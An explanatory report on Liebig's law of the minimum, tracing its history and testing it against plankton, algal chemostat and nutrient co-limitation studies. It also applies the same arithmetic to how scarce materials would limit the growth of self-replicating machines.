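# Liebig's law of the minimum: how the scarcest input limits growth, in living things and in self-replicating machines

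## What the law of the minimum says

A plant needs many substances. According to Liebig's law of the minimum, the one in shortest supply relative to the plant's need determines how much the plant grows, however plentiful the others are. The law comes from nineteenth-century German agricultural chemistry, and ecologists have since applied it to bacteria, plankton and whole lakes.

The German agronomist Carl Sprengel published the idea in 1828, in an article on soil chemistry. He was trying to explain why common salt fertilized some fields but had no effect on others. He reasoned that the unaffected fields either already had enough salt or lacked some other necessary substance. If a plant needs 12 substances, he wrote, it will not grow at all if one is missing, and it will grow poorly if one falls short of the amount "required by the nature of the plant" (translated by van der Ploeg, Böhm and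 Kirkham, 1999, in *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants*). The number 12 seems to be only an illustration, since Sprengel's article lists 20 elements as plant nutrients.

Many agronomists of the time accepted the humus theory, which held that plants live on extracts of decayed organic matter and use a vital force to make minerals such as potassium for themselves. If plants could make their own potassium, they could not run short of it, and the law would make no sense. Sprengel had already challenged the theory in 1826, when he analysed humus extracts, found nitrates, sulfates, chlorides and phosphates in them, and concluded that these salts were the real nutrients.

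The better-known version is by Justus von Liebig, the most famous chemist of his day, who published it in 1855 in a polemic against the field experiments of J. B. Lawes at Rothamsted in England. Modern accounts quote it in three parts. In Liebig's *Principles of Agricultural Chemistry* (1855) these are numbers 41, 44 and 47 in a list of fifty propositions:

- If one necessary constituent is deficient or absent, the soil is barren for every crop that cannot live without it, even with all the others present.
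- With equal supplies from the atmosphere, crops are in direct proportion to the minerals that the farmer supplies in manure.
- In a soil already rich in minerals, the produce "cannot be increased by adding more of the same substances".

The second and third parts are consistent because they describe different stretches of a single curve. Yield rises in a straight line while the added substance is the scarcest input, then stops rising once something else is.

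Historians credit both men because Sprengel had the idea first and Liebig got people to believe it. Liebig's first book on agriculture, published in 1840, gave views on humus and mineral fertilizers very close to Sprengel's without acknowledging him, and Sprengel complained about this for years. That book did not discuss the law of the minimum, and van der Ploeg and colleagues find no clear formulation by Liebig until 1862, more than three decades after Sprengel's. But Liebig was a celebrity with a combative style, and he was writing when people in Europe and America were worried about worn-out soils and famine. The 1840 book had gone through more than 20 editions and reprints by 1848. In 1955 the association of German agricultural research stations honored both men by creating a Sprengel-Liebig Medal. Some papers now use the name "Sprengel–Liebig law", including *Law of the Minimum Paradoxes*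 (2009), but "Liebig's law" remains common.

### Scarce relative to need

"Scarcest" is the word in the law that readers most often misunderstand. The scarcest input is the one whose supply is smallest relative to its requirement, the amount needed to build one unit of the organism, so it need not be the least abundant. A plant needs far less iron than nitrogen, for example, so a soil can hold much less iron than nitrogen and still have iron to spare.

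Liebig used silica as an example. If repeated harvests strip a field of soluble silica but leave everything else in place, a crop that needs silica will no longer grow there, though a crop that doesn't need it may still do well for years. Because crops have different requirements, a chemical analysis of the soil alone can't identify the scarcest input.

Liebig distinguished the total mineral content of a soil, which he called its capital, from the soluble part that roots can take up, which he called "moveable capital". The modern word for the second is availability, meaning the part of an element present in a form and place from which the grower can take it up. The total can be far larger than the available part. Liebig later cited the black earth of Russia, which by analysis held 700 to 1000 times the potash that a full beet crop needs, yet after three or four years of beet no longer gave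 a profitable crop without manure.

An essential input is one that growth stops without and that no other input can replace. Liebig called the necessary substances "all of equal value", meaning that a plant cannot thrive if any one of them is absent, however little of it the plant uses. The limiting input is the one whose increase, alone, would increase growth. A plant has many essential inputs, and according to the law, one of them is limiting at a given moment.

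Liebig also described how to find the limiting nutrient. If adding only phosphate of lime to a plot increases the crop, phosphate was in short supply. Fertilization experiments in fields and in the sea still use this basic logic.

### The formula

Write $S_j$ for the available supply of input $j$ and $q_j$ for its requirement. Then $S_j/q_j$ is the number of units of organism that input $j$ could build if everything else were unlimited. Final growth $G$, the total number of units built by the time growth stops, is the smallest of these numbers:

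$$G = \min_j \frac{S_j}{q_j}$$

The usual picture of the law is a barrel with staves of unequal length. *Global Constraint Principle for Microbial Growth Law* (2024) explains that such a barrel can hold water only up to the top of its shortest stave.

Economists call the same expression Leontief's production function. If a product takes $n_1$ units of one part and $n_2$ of another, a factory can assemble only as many products as it has complete sets of parts. *Inhibition of bacterial growth by antibiotics* (2025) borrows the function from economics to model a cell's metabolism. It applies the minimum to the rate of production, whereas the formula above gives a final amount.

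The formula also gives the amount of each input left when growth stops, $S_j - q_j G$, which is zero for the limiting input and positive for any input in excess. So the grower consumes every essential input, including the ones that do not limit it. *The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle* (2019) points out that an organism limited by one resource still removes the others from the supply of competing species.

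On this reading, Liebig was slightly wrong to write that the phosphate would have had no effect if any second substance had also been lacking. That holds if the second substance is entirely absent, or at least as scarce as the phosphate. But if a soil has enough phosphate for half a full crop and enough potash for four fifths of one, adding phosphate raises the crop from half to four fifths, where it stays until someone adds potash. Liebig seems to have accepted this, since he later wrote that added phosphoric acid raises the crop until it is in proportion to the next scarcest constituent.

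Liebig illustrated this with a turnip trial by J. Russell of Craigie House. Two plots without manure yielded 340 and 320 hundredweight per acre. With 3 hundredweight of superphosphate (bone ash dissolved in sulphuric acid), the yield was 480. With 5, 6, 7 and 10 hundredweight, it was 497, 535, 499 and 490. The first dose raised the yield a lot and more than tripling it added almost nothing, which is roughly the climb and plateau that the formula predicts. Guano, which contains potash and ammonia as well as phosphate, gave 630 on another plot, well above the plateau. The trial covered only one field, and its soil was uneven enough that the two unmanured plots differed by 20 hundredweight. Liebig also admitted that nobody had tested which ingredient of the superphosphate raised the yield, or whether the potash or the ammonia in the guano caused the further increase.

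### A worked example with plankton

There is a well-known set of values of $q$ for plankton, the drifting organisms that make up most of the living matter in the ocean. Plankton contain on average about 106 atoms of carbon and 16 of nitrogen for every atom of phosphorus. This is the Redfield ratio, named after the oceanographer Alfred Redfield. Redfield, Ketchum and Richards (1963), in *The Influence of Organisms on the Composition of Sea-Water*, give it as the average of two similar sets of analyses, 108 : 15.5 : 1 for plant plankton and 103 : 16.5 : 1 for animal plankton.

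Plankton contain 16 units of nitrogen and 106 of carbon for each unit of phosphorus, counted in atoms. Suppose a body of water holds 32 units of available nitrogen and 1 of phosphorus, with carbon and everything else in excess. The nitrogen is enough for plankton containing 32/16 × 106 = 212 units of carbon, but the phosphorus is enough for only 106. Growth stops at 106 units of carbon, when the phosphorus runs out, and 16 units of nitrogen are left in the water.

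| Water | Nitrogen | Phosphorus | Carbon the nitrogen supports | Carbon the phosphorus supports | Final growth (carbon) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As found | 32 | 1 | 212 | 106 | 106 |
| Nitrogen doubled | 64 | 1 | 424 | 106 | 106 |
| Phosphorus doubled | 32 | 2 | 212 | 212 | 212 |
| Different water, poor in nitrogen | 8 | 1 | 53 | 106 | 53 |

Doubling the nitrogen only leaves more of it unused. Doubling the phosphorus doubles growth, and both elements then run out together. At that point, adding more of either one alone would do nothing, so neither is a limiting input in the strict sense. In the formula, this happens only at an exact balance. According to *Law of the Minimum Paradoxes*, critics of the law usually object that co-limitation, in which two or more inputs limit growth together, is a real phenomenon that a rule about one scarcest factor leaves out.

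The more abundant of two elements can still be the limiting one, as the last row of the table shows. Nitrogen atoms there outnumber phosphorus atoms eight to one, but plankton need sixteen to one, so nitrogen is limiting. In the first three rows phosphorus is also the rarer element in the water, and in the first two it is the limiting one.

Oceanographers often use a nitrogen-to-phosphorus ratio of 16 as the dividing line, taking nitrogen to be limiting below it and phosphorus above it (Geider and La Roche, 2002). This benchmark is convenient, but it rests on assumptions that aren't obvious from the arithmetic.

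### What the formula assumes

The first assumption is that requirements are fixed. The Redfield ratio is an average over many species and places, and individual samples differ from it. Redfield and colleagues cite collections from Long Island Sound in which plant plankton averaged 16 atoms of nitrogen per atom of phosphorus and animal plankton 24, with single samples about 25% off the average. More seriously, a shortage can itself change the requirement. Single-celled algae in a culture short of one element keep dividing for a while and produce cells that contain less of it. If the plankton in the example could manage on half the usual phosphorus, the same single unit of phosphorus would support 212 units of carbon, twice the predicted ceiling.

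How much this matters outside the laboratory is less clear. Redfield and colleagues doubted that wild populations often reach such a state, because mixing keeps bringing up nutrients from deeper water. They expected a uniform composition only across large masses of water, where the deviations average out. The figure of 106 is therefore a reasonable guide to a large stretch of ocean, but not to a single laboratory culture.

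The formula also assumes that one input cannot substitute for another. If two inputs can fully replace each other, such as two sugars for a microbe that can live on either, their contributions add up, and the sum $S_1/q_1 + S_2/q_2$ replaces the minimum. Phosphorus and nitrogen cannot replace each other this way because a cell must take up both to grow. Liebig allowed for some substitution in his twentieth proposition, where he wrote that lime and magnesia can partly replace the alkalies in some plants.

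Finally, the formula requires a closed supply. $S_j$ is a fixed stock that can be used up, and $G$ is what the grower has built when the first stock runs out. Fields and seas also receive a flow, a quantity delivered per unit of time. Weathering frees more minerals from the rock in a field every year, so leaving land fallow can restore it if the rock holds any. In the surface ocean, as Redfield and colleagues note, growth frequently depends on how fast nutrients diffuse into the sunlit layer, and the amount in the water at a given moment is only what the plankton have not yet used. With a steady flow, there may be no final amount for the formula to predict.

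### From plankton to machines

The formula applies to anything, living or not, that builds more of itself from inputs in set proportions, and a machine could do that. A replicator is a machine, or a system of machines, that builds copies of itself from raw materials. Its requirement $q_j$ is the amount of material $j$ in one copy, plus whatever the building process uses up. The formula then gives the number of copies that a site can support.

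Suppose a self-replicating machine needs 900 kilograms of iron and 1 kilogram of copper for each copy, and its site has 900,000 kilograms of iron and 10 kilograms of copper. There is enough iron for 1,000 copies but only enough copper for 10, so copper alone limits growth, even though it makes up only about a thousandth of the machine's mass. After the tenth copy, 891,000 kilograms of iron would be left unused.

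That calculation relies on every assumption above, and each may not hold for a machine. An engineer might redesign the replicator to use a tenth of the copper, wire it with aluminium, or ship copper in from elsewhere. Plankton can make some adjustments of this kind, but they have no engineer to redesign them. Suppose a replicator has all the energy it can use and enough bulk feedstock, the common materials that make up most of its mass. Would a lack of copper, rare earths, or dopants (elements added to a semiconductor in trace amounts to control its electrical behaviour) still stop it, as a lack of phosphorus stops the plankton?

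## Limits on the final amount and limits on the speed of growth

A shortage can cap the total amount of growth, so that growth stops at a certain size however much time passes, or it can cap the speed, so that growth takes longer but need not stop. The minimum formula for final growth describes the cap on the total. A shortage that caps the total might stop a self-replicating machine at ten copies, while one that caps the speed might only delay the millionth copy by a few years.

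The matching rule for speed comes from the British plant physiologist Frederick Blackman. Van der Paauw's *The Indirect Action of External Factors on Photosynthesis* quotes the central sentence of Blackman's *Optima and Limiting Factors* (1905), according to which a process that depends on several factors can run only as fast as the slowest of them allows. In Blackman's account, if an experimenter keeps a leaf in weak, steady light and raises the carbon dioxide around it, the rate of photosynthesis rises in a straight line, then abruptly levels off when light becomes the slowest factor. Liebig's law gives a curve of the same shape, but for the size of the crop instead of the amount of photosynthesis per hour. Blackman's rule also covers temperature, which, unlike an ingredient, cannot run out.

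Plant physiologists argued for decades about how abruptly one limit on photosynthesis gives way to another. Harder reported in 1921 that when one factor was low, raising another still sped up photosynthesis, which gives a smooth curve. Van den Honert then grew the alga *Hormidium* in a film one cell thick and got an almost perfectly sharp break for carbon dioxide. He concluded that the gas's slow diffusion through the water limited the rate at low concentrations, because warming the culture made little difference there. For light he got a smooth curve, which he blamed on the uneven lighting of the two sides of each cell. That explanation is reasonable, since many sharp breaks at slightly different points average out to a smooth bend. But Warburg had found a smooth curve for carbon dioxide in experiments where diffusion played no part, and van den Honert allowed that his sharp break might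 be an exception. The dispute does not affect the difference between a limit on speed and a limit on the total.

### Telling the two apart

A scarce nutrient can limit the final size of a population without limiting how fast it grows at first. In *Vitamin B12 and Marine Ecology*, Droop (1961) grew the single-celled alga *Monochrysis lutheri*, which needs vitamin B12, at concentrations of the vitamin from 0.1 to 100 picograms per millilitre (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram). The final number of cells rose in proportion to the vitamin, with each picogram supporting about 550,000 cells. The initial rate of division averaged 1.1 a day and did not change significantly over this thousandfold range. Cultures with little vitamin therefore started out about as fast as those with plenty, but stopped much sooner. If the initial rate had lasted until the vitamin ran out, a thousand times more vitamin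 would have extended growth by only about nine days, because a population grows a thousandfold in about ten doublings.

Saito, Goepfert and Ritt (2008), in *Some thoughts on the concept of colimitation*, note that a litre of seawater holds about 2,000 micromoles of dissolved inorganic carbon, a lot compared with what plankton need. But only about 1% of it is carbon dioxide. Most of the rest is bicarbonate, which turns into carbon dioxide slowly unless an enzyme speeds up the reaction. Oceanographers therefore usually treat carbon as a possible limit on how fast plankton grow, not on how much plankton the water can support. Many plankton also take up bicarbonate directly, so they can partly avoid even the limit on speed.

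Both limits can appear in a single flask. Saito and colleagues describe cultures in which a chemical buffer holds most of the cobalt and zinc and releases them gradually. While the algae are few, the low concentration of free metal limits their growth rate. Once there are many, they need more metal than the buffer can provide, and the shortage limits the yield, either because the buffer releases metal too slowly or because the metal has run out. Whether zinc is limiting can therefore change within days in the same culture.

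### Growth on nutrients already inside the cell

*Vitamin B12 and Marine Ecology* (Droop, 1968) reported that the growth rate of the alga *Monochrysis* depended directly on the concentration of vitamin B12 inside its cells, which Droop called the cell quota. The standard formula of the time used the nutrient concentration in the surrounding water instead, and it failed when Droop tested it with B12. It made the growth rate proportional to $s/(K_s + s)$, where $s$ is the concentration in the water and $K_s$ is the concentration at which growth runs at half its maximum speed.

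Droop (1970), in *Vitamin B12 and marine ecology*, repeated part of the work with the diatom *Skeletonema costatum*. He used a chemostat, a vessel of constant volume into which fresh medium flows while the same volume of culture flows out. If the population in the vessel is steady, the cells must be multiplying exactly as fast as the outflow removes them, so an experimenter can set the growth rate with a pump. Droop ran two of these from February to May 1969 and measured the vitamin in the cells and in the water at twenty steady states. His results fit the equation

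$$\mu = \mu_m\left(1 - \frac{k_Q}{Q}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the growth rate, $Q$ is the cell quota, $\mu_m$ is the rate that growth would approach if the quota were unlimited, and $k_Q$ is the subsistence quota, the level at which growth stops. For *Skeletonema*, $k_Q$ was 23.2 picograms per microlitre of cell volume and $\mu_m$ was 1.27 per day. At the fastest flow, the cells held 107 picograms per microlitre, more than four times the subsistence quota. For that quota, the equation gives a growth rate of 0.996 per day, and the measured rate was 0.998. The points scatter more at slow flows. At a growth rate of about 0.25 per day, the quota ranged from 27 to 37 picograms per microlitre.

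The concentration in the water was a much worse guide. When Droop calculated $K_s$ from it, the result varied more than tenfold, though $K_s$ was supposed to be constant. In *Monochrysis* he had traced the problem to a protein that the cells excrete, which binds the vitamin and keeps them from taking it up, so the total amount in the water again differed from the amount available. He suspected the same in *Skeletonema* but had no time to check before presenting the work at a symposium.

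The equation explains why a cell can keep dividing after the outside supply is gone. Algae at first take up the scarce vitamin much faster than they need it, which Droop called "luxury consumption". A cell with a quota above $k_Q$ has some to spare, and when it divides, its two daughters share the vitamin. Each division lowers the quota and slows the next one, until the quota falls to $k_Q$ and division stops.

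Droop's equation can also give the final amount, by a short piece of arithmetic that is not his. Suppose the cells hold a total amount $C$ of the vitamin, take up no more and lose none. If the population is $x$, the quota is $Q = C/x$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \mu_m\,x\left(1 - \frac{x}{C/k_Q}\right)$$

This is the logistic equation, the standard model of a population that levels off at a ceiling. The ceiling here is $C/k_Q$, the minimum formula for a single input, with the subsistence quota as the requirement. So one equation contains both kinds of limit, with the quota setting the speed of growth at each moment and the total amount of vitamin setting the final population.

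With the *Skeletonema* figures, cells that started with a quota of 107 and got no more vitamin could increase 4.6-fold, or a little over two doublings. The first doubling would take about 0.8 days and the second about 1.7. This assumes that the equation, which Droop fitted to steady cultures, also holds while the quota is falling.

B12 is a special case because it forms part of an enzyme and does not build the bulk of the cell. Droop wondered whether his equation would also hold for a structural nutrient, and found that it fitted another researcher's data on nitrate and the alga *Isochrysis galbana*. He cautioned that two nutrients and three organisms did not prove a general rule. *In defence of the Cell Quota model of micro-algal growth* (Droop, 2003) later found that his model fitted 20 of 21 data sets better than a rival model did. Droop was defending his own equation, but that alone is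 unlikely to explain such a wide margin.

For a machine, the quota would be something like its store of spare copper. A store delays the effect of a shortage but doesn't change how the supply behaves once the store is empty.

### A fixed stock

How a scarce input affects a growing population depends on how the supply arrives. The arithmetic in the rest of this section is original to this report. It describes a population of machines with a total mass of $M$ tonnes, which needs $q$ tonnes of the scarce input for each tonne of new machine. It assumes that everything else is plentiful and that machines do not wear out. With enough of the scarce input, the population grows exponentially at rate $r$, adding $rM$ tonnes a year. If $r$ is 1 a year, the population doubles about every eight months.

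With a fixed stock of $S$ tonnes, the minimum formula applies directly, and growth ends when the population reaches

$$M_{\text{final}} = \frac{S}{q}$$

ignoring the small mass of the first machine. With a stock of 1 million tonnes and $q$ = 1%, the ceiling is 100 million tonnes. A 100-tonne first machine growing at $r$ = 1 a year would get there in just under 14 years.

Multiplying the stock by ten raises the ceiling tenfold, but exponential growth covers a factor of ten in only 3.3 doublings, so the population would reach its new ceiling of 1 billion tonnes 2.3 years later than it would have reached the old one. Cutting the requirement to a tenth has the same effect. A large stock therefore allows a large population but doesn't sustain exponential growth for long.

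The shortage also comes with little warning. The last doubling uses half of the stock, so eight months before the stock runs out, half of it is still in the ground and the population is growing at full speed.

### A fixed flow

Now suppose the scarce input arrives at a steady $F$ tonnes a year, as from a mine that cannot expand. A population of mass $M$ growing at rate $r$ needs $qrM$ tonnes of it a year. While that is less than $F$, the shortage has no effect at all. Growth stays exponential until the need equals the flow, at

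$$M = \frac{F}{qr}$$

After that, the population can add only as much machine as each year's delivery allows, which is $F/q$ tonnes a year. Growth becomes linear.

With $F$ = 1,000 tonnes a year, $q$ = 1% and $r$ = 1 a year, growth changes from exponential to linear when the population reaches 100,000 tonnes. From then on it adds 100,000 tonnes a year, so its next three doublings take one, two and four years. Ten years after the change, its mass is 1.1 million tonnes. If it had kept growing exponentially, it would have reached 2.2 billion tonnes.

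The flow caps the number of tonnes added per year. Given enough time, the population can still grow to any size, but it can no longer multiply by a constant factor each year, which is the limit that matters for most questions about self-replication.

The calculation assumes that nobody stores the input that the young population leaves unused. With storage and a 100-tonne first machine, exponential growth continues for about two more years, to roughly 910,000 tonnes. When the stockpile runs out, growth drops from 910,000 tonnes a year to 100,000, a more abrupt change than without storage.

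Wear would matter more in the long run. If 5% of the machines wore out each year and nobody recovered the scarce input from the scrap, the population would level off at 2 million tonnes, where the whole supply of that input would go into replacing worn-out machines. The cell populations in Droop's chemostats levelled off for a similar reason, with a steady supply of vitamin and a steady loss of cells. Full recycling would remove this ceiling and bring back linear growth.

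### A population that gathers its own supply

Both calculations so far treat the supply as something the population cannot change. But a larger population of machines could dig more mines. Suppose that one tonne of machine, working for $a$ days, does everything needed to build another tonne except gather the scarce input. Suppose also that one tonne of machine needs $c$ days to gather one tonne of that input. Each new tonne of machine contains only $q$ tonnes of it, so gathering adds $qc$ days of work. Building a tonne takes $a + qc$ days in total, and the population grows at the rate

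$$r = \frac{1}{a + qc}$$

If $a$, $q$ and $c$ stay the same, so does $r$, and growth stays exponential. Twice as many machines gather twice as much of the scarce input, so the supply grows as fast as the need. The table uses $a$ = 100 days and $q$ = 0.001, or one kilogram of scarce input per tonne of machine.

| Days to gather one tonne of scarce input ($c$) | Days of work per tonne of machine | Growth rate, compared with free supply | Doubling time |
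| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 69 days |
| 10,000 | 110 | 91% | 76 days |
| 100,000 | 200 | 50% | 139 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1,100 | 9% | 762 days |

When $c$ is 10,000 days, a tonne of the scarce input takes a hundred times as much work as all the rest of a tonne of machine, but it lowers the growth rate by only 9% because each machine needs so little of it. At 1,000,000 days, growth is 11 times slower, and a population that would have doubled in ten weeks takes about two years. The rate halves when $c = a/q$, which here is 100,000 days. How much an element slows growth depends on the size of $qc$ relative to $a$, so neither its rarity nor the difficulty of extracting it is enough to determine the effect.

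The formula also uses a sum where Liebig and Blackman use a minimum, because the same machines do all the work and an hour saved on any task is available for the others. At $c$ = 10,000 days, eliminating the work of obtaining the scarce input would save 10 days per tonne, and so would cutting the rest of the work by 10%. Obtaining scarce inputs takes work in living cells too. Saito and colleagues point out that plankton that can take up metals bound to organic molecules probably expend extra effort to do so.

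A scarce input therefore caps growth when it comes as a fixed stock or a fixed flow, and only slows it when the population can keep gathering more with the same effort per tonne. That effort, $c$, is likely to rise as the population grows, because miners usually take the easy deposits first. If it rises in proportion to the population's mass, so that $c = bM$ with $b$ constant, growth approaches a constant $1/(qb)$ tonnes a day, the same straight-line growth as with a fixed flow. If it rises without limit as the last of the element disappears, the element is in effect a fixed stock. The same scarce input could therefore barely slow a population at first and later stop its growth, without any change in the population's design.

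## One limiting input or several at once

Under Liebig's law, two inputs limit growth together only at an exact balance. Rival rules let several shortages hold growth back at once, and the simplest of them is the multiplicative rule. Let $g_j$ be the growth that a plant would reach if input $j$ alone were short, as a fraction of its growth with everything in plenty. The strict minimum rule and the multiplicative rule then give

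$$G_{\text{strict}} = \min_j g_j \qquad\qquad G_{\text{mult}} = \prod_j g_j$$

If three inputs are each scarce enough to halve growth on its own, the strict rule gives half of full growth, while the multiplicative rule gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or one eighth. Fixing one of the three shortages would not change growth under the strict rule but would double it under the multiplicative one. Under both rules, growth is zero if an essential input is absent, and it never exceeds what the scarcest input alone would allow.

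Arthur Wallace promoted the multiplicative rule for crops under the name "law of the maximum", and counted about 70 factors that affect growth. Two crop results in its favour, as percentages of the best growth:

| Crop and shortages | Each shortage alone | Strict rule | Multiplicative rule | Measured with both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soybeans, low phosphorus and low nitrogen | 83% and 71% | 71% | 59% | 57% |
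| Wheat, low moisture and low nitrogen | 66% and 27% | 27% | 18% | 18% |

The multiplicative rule is clearly closer here, but supporters of a rule tend to pick examples that fit it. The rule also gives odd results when there are many factors. If all 70 factors were at 90%, it would predict that the crop reaches less than a thousandth of its full growth.

A field's average yield can also follow the multiplicative rule when each plant follows the strict rule. Suppose that a random half of the plants get no nitrogen and, independently, a random half get no phosphorus. Either shortage alone would halve the harvest. With both, only a quarter of the plants have both nutrients and grow, so the harvest falls to 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter, of its full size. A cleaner test uses a single species in a well-mixed vessel.

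### Tests on a single species

Droop published such a test in 1974. He grew the alga *Monochrysis lutheri* in chemostats with two nutrients that might run short, phosphorus and vitamin B12, and related the growth rate to the amounts of both inside and outside the cells. If both nutrients allow the same maximum rate, the strict version of his earlier cell-quota equation is

$$\mu = \mu_m \min_j\left(1 - \frac{k_j}{Q_j}\right)$$

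where $Q_j$ is the quota of nutrient $j$ and $k_j$ is its subsistence quota. Suppose a cell holds twice its subsistence quota of the vitamin and four times its subsistence quota of phosphorus. The vitamin alone would allow 50% of the maximum rate and the phosphorus 75%. The strict rule gives 50%, and the multiplicative rule gives 37.5%. If the cell's phosphorus then doubles, the strict rule still gives 50%, but the multiplicative figure rises to about 44%.

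Droop found the strict pattern, in which the nutrient with the smallest ratio of quota to subsistence quota controlled growth and the other had no effect. According to Droop's *The nutrient status of algal cells in batch culture*, seven equations with a single set of constants describe any steady state of these cultures, whichever nutrient is limiting. Their only inputs are the concentrations of the two nutrients in the inflow and the rate at which fresh medium replaces the old. But cells adapted to slow growth had different constants from cells adapted to fast growth, so even in this experiment the requirements were not completely fixed.

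The strict rule was less accurate for the marine bacterium *Phaeobacter inhibens*. *Non-Redfield, nutrient synergy and flexible internal elemental stoichiometry in a marine bacterium* compared the bacterium's growth over a range of ammonium and phosphate concentrations with the rule's predictions. The two matched only when ammonium was very scarce, below about 1 millimole per litre. Above that, both the growth rate and the final mass of cells were mostly larger than predicted.

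This is also a problem for the multiplicative rule, which never predicts more growth than the strict rule. A flexible recipe could explain the extra growth. The method may also account for part of the gap. The predictions used median growth curves for each nutrient, which would understate the growth each nutrient could support if the medians included cultures that were short of the other nutrient.

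### Two nutrients together in the field

In many experiments, ecologists have added nitrogen to one plot or tank, phosphorus to another, and both to a third, then compared growth with an untreated control. *Global analysis of nitrogen and phosphorus limitation of primary producers* (Elser, Bracken and colleagues, 2007) pooled 653 such experiments in fresh water, 243 in the sea and 173 on land. The experiments lasted about a week for plankton and about six years for tundra.

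On average, adding nitrogen and phosphorus together increased growth more than adding either alone, in fresh water, on land and in the sea. Nitrogen alone and phosphorus alone had about equal effects in fresh water and on land, but nitrogen had the larger effect in the sea. Most of the marine experiments were in shallow coastal water or estuaries, where phosphorus-rich pollution may have exaggerated the need for nitrogen.

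These are average effects, and an average can hide many different responses. Harpole, Ngai and colleagues (2011), in *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities*, therefore sorted the 641 experiments in this collection that had all four treatments. In more than half of them, the two nutrients had some kind of synergy, usually meaning that the increase from adding both was larger than the two separate increases put together. In 28%, the response fitted a strict definition of co-limitation, of which there were two forms:

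- Simultaneous co-limitation: neither nutrient has an effect alone, but both together do.
- Independent co-limitation: each nutrient increases growth when added alone.

Harpole and colleagues distinguished these from serial limitation, in which one nutrient has an effect alone and the other helps only once the first has been added. Liebig described serial limitation, which also produces synergy, so the figure of more than half is weak evidence against the strict rule.

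Elser and colleagues thought the synergy most likely arose because adding one nutrient soon makes the other limiting. This would happen often if the natural supplies are nearly in balance. Suppose a lake has enough nitrogen for 110 units of algae and enough phosphorus for 100, and the algae follow the law of the minimum exactly. An experimenter then multiplies one or both supplies by five.

| Treatment | Algae the nitrogen supports | Algae the phosphorus supports | Growth |
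| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 110 | 100 | 100 |
| Nitrogen × 5 | 550 | 100 | 100 |
| Phosphorus × 5 | 110 | 500 | 110 |
| Both × 5 | 550 | 500 | 500 |

The synergy is very large, but only one nutrient is limiting in each row. Harpole and colleagues counted a treatment as having an effect only if it raised growth at least 38.5% above the control. The 10% increase from phosphorus falls below that threshold, so they would classify this lake as simultaneously co-limited. They accepted that simultaneous co-limitation could be a special case of Liebig's law in which two equally scarce nutrients act as one.

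Independent co-limitation is much better evidence against the strict rule, because a single grower with a fixed recipe cannot respond to each of two nutrients when it is added alone. The 28% includes simultaneous co-limitation as well, so the share of experiments showing independent co-limitation is smaller. That share also depends on the threshold. When Harpole and colleagues lowered the threshold, many more experiments counted as independent co-limitation. When they raised it, more experiments counted as simultaneous co-limitation or as no response. They had chosen 38.5% because it best reproduced the results of ordinary significance tests in the 124 experiments that reported enough data to run them.

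Of the 641 experiments, 35% showed no sign of nutrient limitation, and Harpole (2016) cites a global study that found no evidence that nutrients limited plant growth at about a quarter of sites. Another factor, such as water or light, may have limited growth there.

### Co-limitation inside the cell

Some co-limitation comes from the chemistry of the cell. Saito and colleagues distinguished three kinds in 2008, which *Law of the Minimum Paradoxes* summarizes.

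In independent co-limitation, two nutrients with different functions, such as nitrogen and phosphorus, are both scarce enough to be limiting. (Harpole and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where adding either nutrient alone has an effect.) Independent co-limitation is compatible with the strict rule, since an organism may live near the point where limitation switches from one nutrient to the other. In chemostats with bacteria or yeast, researchers have found a zone between carbon limitation and nitrogen limitation where both nutrients are too scarce in the water to detect. The zone is very narrow when the cells grow fast and widens as growth slows.

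Droop's equation suggests why. A fast-growing cell needs a large quota of every nutrient, while a slow-growing one can live on a small quota or store a large one. Slow-growing cells can therefore use up both nutrients over a wider range of supplies. But because cells can take up more of a nutrient than they currently need (luxury consumption), a nutrient that has vanished from the water may not be limiting growth.

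In the second kind, biochemical substitution, two elements can do the same job. Some marine plankton can use cobalt in place of zinc, so adding either one helps when both are scarce. In the simplest case, with equal requirements, the two supplies add up before they enter the minimum:

$$G = \min\left(\frac{S_{\text{Zn}} + S_{\text{Co}}}{q_{\text{metal}}},\ \frac{S_{\text{P}}}{q_{\text{P}}}\right)$$

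The strict rule still applies here, but to the job that the metals do instead of to each metal separately.

The third kind is biochemically dependent co-limitation, in which a shortage of one element keeps the cell from acquiring another. Zinc and carbon are the usual example. In many plankton, the enzyme that speeds up the conversion of bicarbonate contains zinc, so a cell short of zinc may also be short of carbon. Adding either zinc or carbon dioxide would then help it grow. The supplies are independent in the minimum formula, but here the available carbon depends on the zinc.

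### Communities in which each species has one limit

The field experiments measured whole communities, and a community can respond to two nutrients even if each species in it responds to only one. Suppose species A needs 2 units of nitrogen and 1 of phosphorus for each unit of growth, and species B needs 1 of nitrogen and 2 of phosphorus. The water holds 90 units of each nutrient. A alone would stop at 45 units of growth, when the nitrogen ran out, with half the phosphorus left over. B alone would also stop at 45, with half the nitrogen left over. Together they can reach 30 units each, or 60 in all, and use up both nutrients.

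Adding 30 units of nitrogen raises total growth to 70, because the mixture that uses up both nutrients is now 50 units of A and 20 of B. Adding 30 units of phosphorus instead also gives 70, and adding both gives 80. This is independent co-limitation in Harpole's sense, and it arises from two species with completely fixed recipes. With phosphorus at 90, both nutrients remain limiting for the community at any nitrogen supply between 45 and 180 units, so co-limitation does not require an exact balance.

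The arithmetic shows that such a mixture is possible, but not that competition produces it. In 2008, Danger and colleagues studied whether it does, using a simple model of competition and bacteria in small laboratory ecosystems. According to *Law of the Minimum Paradoxes*, both the model and the experiments supported the idea that species replace one another until the community as a whole uses several resources fully, even while a single factor limits each population.

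Grassland experiments fit this explanation too. Harpole (2016) describes four in which several resources limited plant growth and the number of species fell as the experimenters made more kinds of soil resource plentiful. If species coexist partly because different shortages hold them back, removing the shortages should favour a few species at the expense of the rest. The experiments do not settle the cause, because taller growth also shades out small plants.

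### How adaptation hides the law

A single organism can also become limited by several inputs at once if it can shift effort towards whatever it lacks. The mathematician Alexander Gorban and his colleagues call this the law of the minimum paradox. In their model, every shortage is a harmful pressure, but only the worst one affects the organism's success. The organism has a limited amount of effort, which it can use to reduce any of these pressures.

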